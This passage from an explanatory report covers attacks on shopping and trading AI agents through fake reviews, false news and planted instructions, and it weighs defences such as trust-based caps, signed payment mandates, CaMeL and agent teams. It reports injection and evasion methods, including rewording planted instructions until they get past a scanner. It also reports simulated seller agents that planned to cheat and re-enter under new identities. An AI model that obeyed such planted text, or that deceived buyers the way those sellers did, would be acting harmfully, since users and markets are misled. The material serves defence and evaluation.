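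The researchers tested this instruction on three models with 150 requests each for jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours. It cut the success rate of the planted hazard reports from 68.4% to 3.6%. The rate fell from 65% to 1% on Grok 4.3, from 53% to 1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 88% to 9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agents still mentioned the hazard in 98% of their answers but ruled out a legitimate company in only 4%, down from 91%.

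This is the best result for any simple defence against false evidence in these experiments, but the attacker did not adapt to it. The same reviews appeared with and without the instruction, and the researchers did not try spreading the hazard claim across more accounts or varying its wording. The instruction also addressed only the decision to reject a company for safety reasons, and they did not test it against their fake endorsements or detailed comparisons.

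SearchGEO's defence prompt was broader but helped less. Chen and colleagues told three models to rank evidence in five tiers, check that websites were authentic, require two or three independent sources for each claim, and treat everything they retrieved as possibly hostile. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with and without the prompt.

| Planted evidence | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.7 |
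|---|---|---|---|
| One page with forged expertise | 27% → 25% | 23% → 18% | 25% → 5% |
| Three fake sources that agree | 73% → 55% | 34% → 14% | 30% → 7% |
| Three fake sources that cite one another | 66% → 68% | 61% → 45% | 45% → 25% |
| All attacks | 31% → 25% | 20% → 13% | 17% → 6% |

The results probably differ because these attackers had already supplied what the prompt required. An agent instructed to find three sources may treat a claim as checked once three different websites agree. In Zendel and colleagues' test, the fakes appeared alongside many genuine reviews on the same page. The models and tasks also differed, so the two results don't show which wording is better.

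Other instructions have worked less well. Luo and Chen's warning backfired, and Bi and colleagues' warning only occasionally got agents to look for independent evidence. The software around the model can also affect how vulnerable it is. When Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash inside a standard OpenClaw setup, the success rate of forged expertise rose from 27% to 59%, although the same setup made the other two models safer.

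A second opinion from another AI system may add little. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that agents with the same underlying model or search index can provide much less independent information than you would expect from their number. If they have all read the same fake review, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that review.

### Manufactured independence and bought accounts

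The most serious objection is that attackers can fake independence as well as praise. In work by Metales and colleagues, coordinated sources almost completely defeated the grouping. Better text analysis is unlikely to solve this, because two people who agree on a lie can each write it in their own way. That leaves evidence outside the text, such as who owns a website, how an account pays or when several accounts became active.

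Attackers can also fake account age and history to some extent, by buying old accounts or letting new ones behave normally for months. Checking age and history makes an attack more expensive, but it doesn't prove anything about who is using the account now. The added expense may deter someone who sells a $30 dog toy, but a trader who expects to make $32,000 from a false story can afford far better accounts.

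Sellers can also abandon a bad reputation and start again. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which GPT-4o agents played both buyers and sellers. The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before each decision. With only ratings to restrain them, all the sellers planned to cheat near the end of the simulation, and 63% of checks showed signs that sellers planned to return under a new identity.

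The researchers then let sellers back their claims with a deposit. A seller made $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality and $4 by honestly selling a good one. If the false claim carried an $8 deposit and a buyer successfully challenged it, the seller lost $2. Cheating on a guaranteed product therefore paid less than honesty once buyers challenged more than a quarter of the false claims. Misrepresented sales fell from an average of 46 per run to 14, and total sales rose from 357 to 462.

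A deposit works even if every review is fake, because lying costs the seller money. But the simulation always revealed a product's true quality after the sale, while real buyers and sellers may disagree about why a toy broke. The deposits also did little to reduce cheating when the researchers told sellers that a price war was reducing their profit margins. With only five runs per condition, the smaller differences are uncertain.

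### Costs to honest reviewers and sellers

Grouping reviews accurately by author requires personal data. A payment card, device or home address can distinguish thirty people from one person with thirty accounts, but someone reviewing a clinic or a former employer may have good reason to stay anonymous. A platform could group the reviews privately and tell agents only which ones probably share an author. Agents would then have to trust the platform, and Gandhi and colleagues' simulations suggest that Amazon has little financial reason to remove fake reviews.

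The prior from the dog-toy example also puts new sellers at a disadvantage. A newcomer with five genuine reviews averaging 4.8 stars scores 4.15, while an established rival with 500 reviews averaging 4.3 scores 4.29, so an agent that buys the highest-scoring toy would never choose the newcomer's. This caution is reasonable for each purchase, since five reviews are weak evidence, but it could keep better products out of the market. Agents could reduce the problem by sometimes choosing a promising newcomer when the product is cheap and easy to return.

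Mistakenly grouping independent reviews does more damage. A toy with twenty genuine reviews averaging 4.6 stars scores 4.38, but its score falls to 3.68 if the agent wrongly decides that one person wrote them all. Honest reviewers who use the same chatbot to polish their English could trigger this mistake, and so could a rival who posts near-copies of a competitor's real reviews. The danger is greater if the model overreacts to warnings. In Metales and colleagues' test, the note about a shared source stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from believing true claims as well as false ones.

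The hardest cases are true warnings that begin with one witness. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that their rule delays action on a genuine safety report until it is corroborated, and they did not measure how much harm the delay might do. Acting on an unconfirmed warning often makes sense for an individual user who has other good companies to choose from. The rule therefore protects honest companies partly by exposing customers to a little more risk.

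An agent could reduce the conflict by separating a warning from the advice that comes with it. It could avoid the accused diving centre, tell the user why, and ignore the reviewer's suggestion of where to go instead. This works less well if the fake reviews accuse every established company, since the attacker's own business may then be the only one left. In that case the agent should probably show the user the unconfirmed reports and let them choose.

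Trading agents face a similar problem but have less time to solve it. The first true report of a chief executive's arrest may also come from one outlet, and the price may move before a second outlet confirms it. An agent that waits for confirmation will sometimes miss the chance to trade on a real event. If it acts at once, it needs a limit on how much it can buy or sell based on a single report.

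## Limiting what one unverified claim can cause

Even a careful agent will sometimes believe a false claim, so its owner also needs to limit how much each mistake can cost.

### Smaller orders for weaker evidence

Wang and Saxena propose tying the size of a trade to the evidence for it. Software outside the model would give each news item a trust score between 0 and 1, based on market data, the company named and agreement among sources. A simple version of the limit is

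largest order = trust score × account value

Suppose the account holds $20,000 and any unconfirmed claim gets a score of 0.05, which limits an order based on it to 5% of the account, or $1,000. Without a cap, each favourable false text led Wang and Saxena's agent to trade about $16,000. If the share price falls 30% when the claim is exposed as false, the owner loses $300 instead of $4,800.

The cap also makes the lie less profitable. In the earlier example of a fake takeover story, deceived traders bought 800,000 shares at about $20, and the attacker made $32,000. A thousand agents with this cap would buy about 50,000 shares, and the attacker would make $2,000.

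The limit has to apply to each origin, not to each post. Otherwise, one person with ten accounts could get the agent to spend $10,000. An agent that believes a new lie every day could also commit the whole account within 20 days, so the owner needs a second limit on the total the agent can commit based on unconfirmed claims.

It is harder to work out which claim caused an order. The software could run the decision twice, with and without the unconfirmed report, and let the two orders differ by at most $1,000. This would also limit the effect of false bad news that makes the agent cancel a planned purchase, which a limit on order size would miss. But suppose the agent planned to buy $16,000 of a company's shares and then read an unconfirmed report that the chief executive had been arrested. If the report were true, the rule would still make the agent buy at least $15,000 of the shares, so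 it would be better to postpone the purchase.

A cap reduces gains from true news as much as losses from false news. Wang and Saxena put the typical rise in a takeover target's share price at 16%. At that rate, the capped agent would make $160 instead of $2,560 on a true takeover rumour. The cap doesn't make the agent right more often, so it mainly suits owners who can't tell how many such reports are false or who care more about avoiding large losses than about missing gains. Wang and Saxena have not tested the cap.

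### Waiting before acting

A delay gives others time to deny or confirm a report. In the simulated crash from *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the price recovered within minutes, so an agent that waited could have avoided selling near the bottom. But Wang and Saxena estimate in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that the advantage from trading on real news fades within seconds to minutes, so even a short delay can erase most of it.

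If every agent waits exactly ten minutes and nobody has exposed the lie by then, they will all still sell at the same time. Random delays would spread out their orders, much as different decision intervals did in the simulation.

Shoppers lose less than traders by waiting, since it usually doesn't matter if a dog toy arrives a day later. But fake reviews may stay online for months, so waiting only helps if someone uses the time to check the reviews.

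### What a signed mandate records

Payment protocols can enforce a user's limits outside the agent. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2 records what the user has authorised in digitally signed *mandates*. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers the payment.

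If the user is present, they see and approve the final basket on a screen that no language model controls. If they want the agent to buy later, they approve *open* mandates that set limits in advance. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible limits, including a price range, a total budget for repeated purchases, a list of allowed sellers and a range of payment dates.

A purchase of a dog toy in the user's absence could work like this:

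1. The agent drafts open mandates for one dog toy costing up to $30, from any of three named shops, and the user approves them.
2. The agent reads reviews and chooses a $28 toy.
3. The shop signs a record of the basket.
4. The agent signs *closed* mandates for this purchase. They contain a digital fingerprint of the basket, so nobody can use them for a different one.
5. The shop and the user's digital wallet check the mandates against the user's limits, and the wallet releases the payment.
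6. The shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

Now suppose the seller wrote all the toy's reviews.

| Question | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the signatures valid? | Shop and wallet | Yes |
| Does the basket match the one the shop signed? | Shop | Yes |
| Is the price within the limit? | Wallet | Yes |
| Is the shop on the user's list? | Wallet | Yes |
| Are the reviews honest? | Nobody | Unknown |

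A purchase can be validly authorised and still be a mistake. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, explain that AP2 protects a transaction's details after signing, but not the catalogue data and other text that shaped the basket. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) similarly finds that AP2 controls what the agent executes but not how it reached its decision.

The limits still cap the user's loss on this purchase at $30, and the list of shops keeps out fake stores, though not fake reviews within a real marketplace. But the limits work only if somebody sets and checks them. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents leaves them blank. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) lists unenforced limits on sellers among 14 vulnerabilities in AP2's sample code.

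The card industry is working on similar records. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has published a draft framework for purchases by agents. It would let the companies handling a payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In September, three payment companies launched a joint "Know-Your-Agent" framework for verifying agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). These systems could expose an impostor or an agent that exceeded its authority, but a genuine agent misled by a fake review would pass both checks.

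Signed records may make it harder for a deceived user to get a refund. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that in a dispute, a card network can compare the purchase with the user's signed mandate. If they match, the seller has good evidence that the user authorised the purchase. The user would need a separate log of what the agent had read to show that fake reviews caused the purchase.

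### A lie that passes every check

Louck and colleagues tested AI models with false claims from sellers, for example that a cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommended the more expensive product in 73% of 90 trials, GPT-5.5 in 41% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. The researchers then checked 68 baskets from successful attacks against the sellers' listings and rejected none, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

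They therefore required the user to confirm the extra spending whenever the user had set no budget and the agent chose anything but the cheapest matching product. This rule flagged all 68 baskets. It also flagged all 16 honest purchases in which a more expensive product was the right choice and the user had set no budget, but none of the eight in which the user had set one.

Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. This seems too optimistic, because in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, planted text moved the agent to a more expensive T-shirt that was still within budget. A rule that accepts any price within the budget would miss this. It would also miss a bad toy with fake reviews if that toy was the cheapest available.

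### Asking the user

The test had no human participants, so it measured how often the rule would trigger a confirmation request but couldn't measure how often users would reject a bad purchase. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the rule offers little protection if users approve everything automatically.

Users may well approve purchases without checking them if most confirmation prompts are false alarms. Suppose that deception causes 1% of purchases, and a rule flags all of these along with 20% of honest purchases. In 1,000 purchases, the user would see 10 prompts about deceptive purchases and 198 about honest ones. After approving dozens of honest purchases, many people would stop reading the prompts. Asking only about purchases above $100 would reduce this fatigue, but attackers could then concentrate on cheaper products.

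A prompt that shows the user why the agent chose a product, not just its name and price, could also help. For example, it could state that the agent rejected another toy, which costs $14 less, because the seller calls it discontinued, and that no other source confirms this. The user could then check that one claim without repeating the whole search.

Under AP2, a merchant can also require the user to return and confirm a purchase, for instance when the original request didn't name a specific product. Banks and wallets can challenge a payment. But a dishonest seller has no reason to ask for confirmation, and a bank is unlikely to know whether a toy's reviews are real. AP2 also recommends short-lived mandates and notifications about purchases the agent makes alone. A notification comes too late to stop a purchase, but it may give the user time to return the product.

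For trades, approval works best with a cap. The agent could buy $1,000 of shares immediately and ask the owner about the remaining $15,000. If the news is true but the owner is asleep, the owner would miss only part of the gain.

### Separating instructions from data

Some defences stop an agent from following instructions in text written by strangers. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model plans the task and another reads untrusted text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that the planning model never sees the results of tool calls, and the reading model makes no decisions. Software around both models tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025).

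For the dog toy, the planner might write a short program that opens five listings, gets a durability score for each toy from the reader, and buys the highest-scoring toy under $30. An instruction in a review for AI shoppers to send money elsewhere has no effect, because the reader can't make payments and the program contains no such step.

But if a fake review states that the toy survived a year with a large dog, the reader may score it 9 out of 10, and the program then buys it as planned. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes attacks that give an agent a different task from attacks that feed false data into the right one. CaMeL's separation stops the first kind, but it can't check whether a review is true. Louck and colleagues note that training a model to reject planted instructions has the same limit.

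CaMeL's record of where data came from could still help enforce a cap by partly solving the problem of linking orders to claims. For example, a policy could block any order above $1,000 that depends on an unconfirmed post. This would be less useful for shopping, where nearly every choice depends on something a stranger wrote. Louck and colleagues also report that CaMeL makes agents somewhat worse at ordinary tasks.

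### Giving the decision to a team

Another way to limit the effect of one claim is to have several agents examine it before anyone trades. Wang and Saxena compared a single trading agent with three kinds of team:

- In a debate, three analysts form their own views and discuss them for two rounds. A trader then reads the whole discussion.
- In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to the trader.
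- In an aggregator team, specialists in company accounts, price data and market mood report to an aggregator, which writes a summary for the trader.

The researchers tested one false text of each kind on eight stocks, five times each. The table shows how often the trade changed between buying, selling and holding.

| False text | Single agent | Debate | Chain | Aggregator team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
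| Invented event | 100% | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| General sentiment | 38% | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| One-sided evidence | 62% | 88% | 47% | 20% |
| Invented indicators | 88% | 78% | 28% | 3% |
| Sources that seem to agree | 88% | 88% | 53% | 10% |
| All texts | 75% | 74% | 28% | 9% |

These rates use the single agent's ordinary decisions as the baseline. With each team's own ordinary decisions as the baseline, the rates were 84% for debate, 31% for the chain and 10% for the aggregator team.

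Debate failed because the analysts had all read the same false text and, according to Wang and Saxena, the trader treated their agreement as a real consensus. In the aggregator team, the specialists' other findings cast doubt on the claim, and the trader received a cautious summary. The false story appeared in some agent's output in every run with all three teams, so the successful teams didn't filter it out, but their traders declined to act on it.

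This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the teams differed in the analysts' roles, whether they talked to each other and what the trader read. Any of these could have caused the difference in results.

The sample is also small, with only eight stocks and one text of each kind. All the specialists read the same feed, so even the aggregator team could not independently confirm a reported arrest. With ordinary news, the aggregator team made the same eight decisions as the single agent, but only one of them was a trade. The test therefore can't show whether the team would act on a true report of an arrest or ignore that too. Extra agents also delay trades, which is costly when the news is real.

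### Measuring whether a defence works

An agent that ignores all news can't fall for a false story, so a low attack success rate alone is weak evidence that a defence is useful. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences at the same *false-positive rate*, the share of genuine content that a defence wrongly blocks or discounts.

Suppose one filter lets 10% of attacks succeed but blocks 20% of genuine news, while another lets 30% succeed and blocks 5%. These figures don't show which filter is better. A fair test would adjust the first filter until it also blocked 5% of genuine news. If 45% of attacks then succeeded, the second filter would be better at that setting. Even at a 5% rate, an agent that reads 240 genuine headlines a day would still lose 12 of them.

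The test set also needs true reports of arrests, resignations and takeovers, which are the hardest to tell from fakes. Without them, a filter that blocks every report of an arrest would do well.

Researchers who test caps should report the money at risk as well as the number of changed decisions. A false story might make an agent buy $1,000 of shares instead of none, when it would have bought $16,000 without the cap. A test that counts only changed decisions would record this as a successful attack and miss the cap's benefit.

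Tests of a defence should also include attackers who adapt to it. Louck and colleagues showed two language models the verdicts of a scanner that detects planted instructions, and let them keep rewording the text to try to get it past the scanner. The models succeeded with 79% of the instructions to alter a basket and 17% of those to retrieve another user's payment details. In a separate test, the scanner wrongly flagged 12% of harmless content.

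An attack's route can also change its result. When Louck and colleagues pasted a false product claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the same claim on a web page, it followed the claim in all 12 trials, so a test that used only the chat box would have missed the problem.

An attacker adapting to a position cap might spread one story across many accounts or post a new story every week. Each order could then stay within its limit, so researchers would need to measure the total amount the agent commits over the whole campaign.
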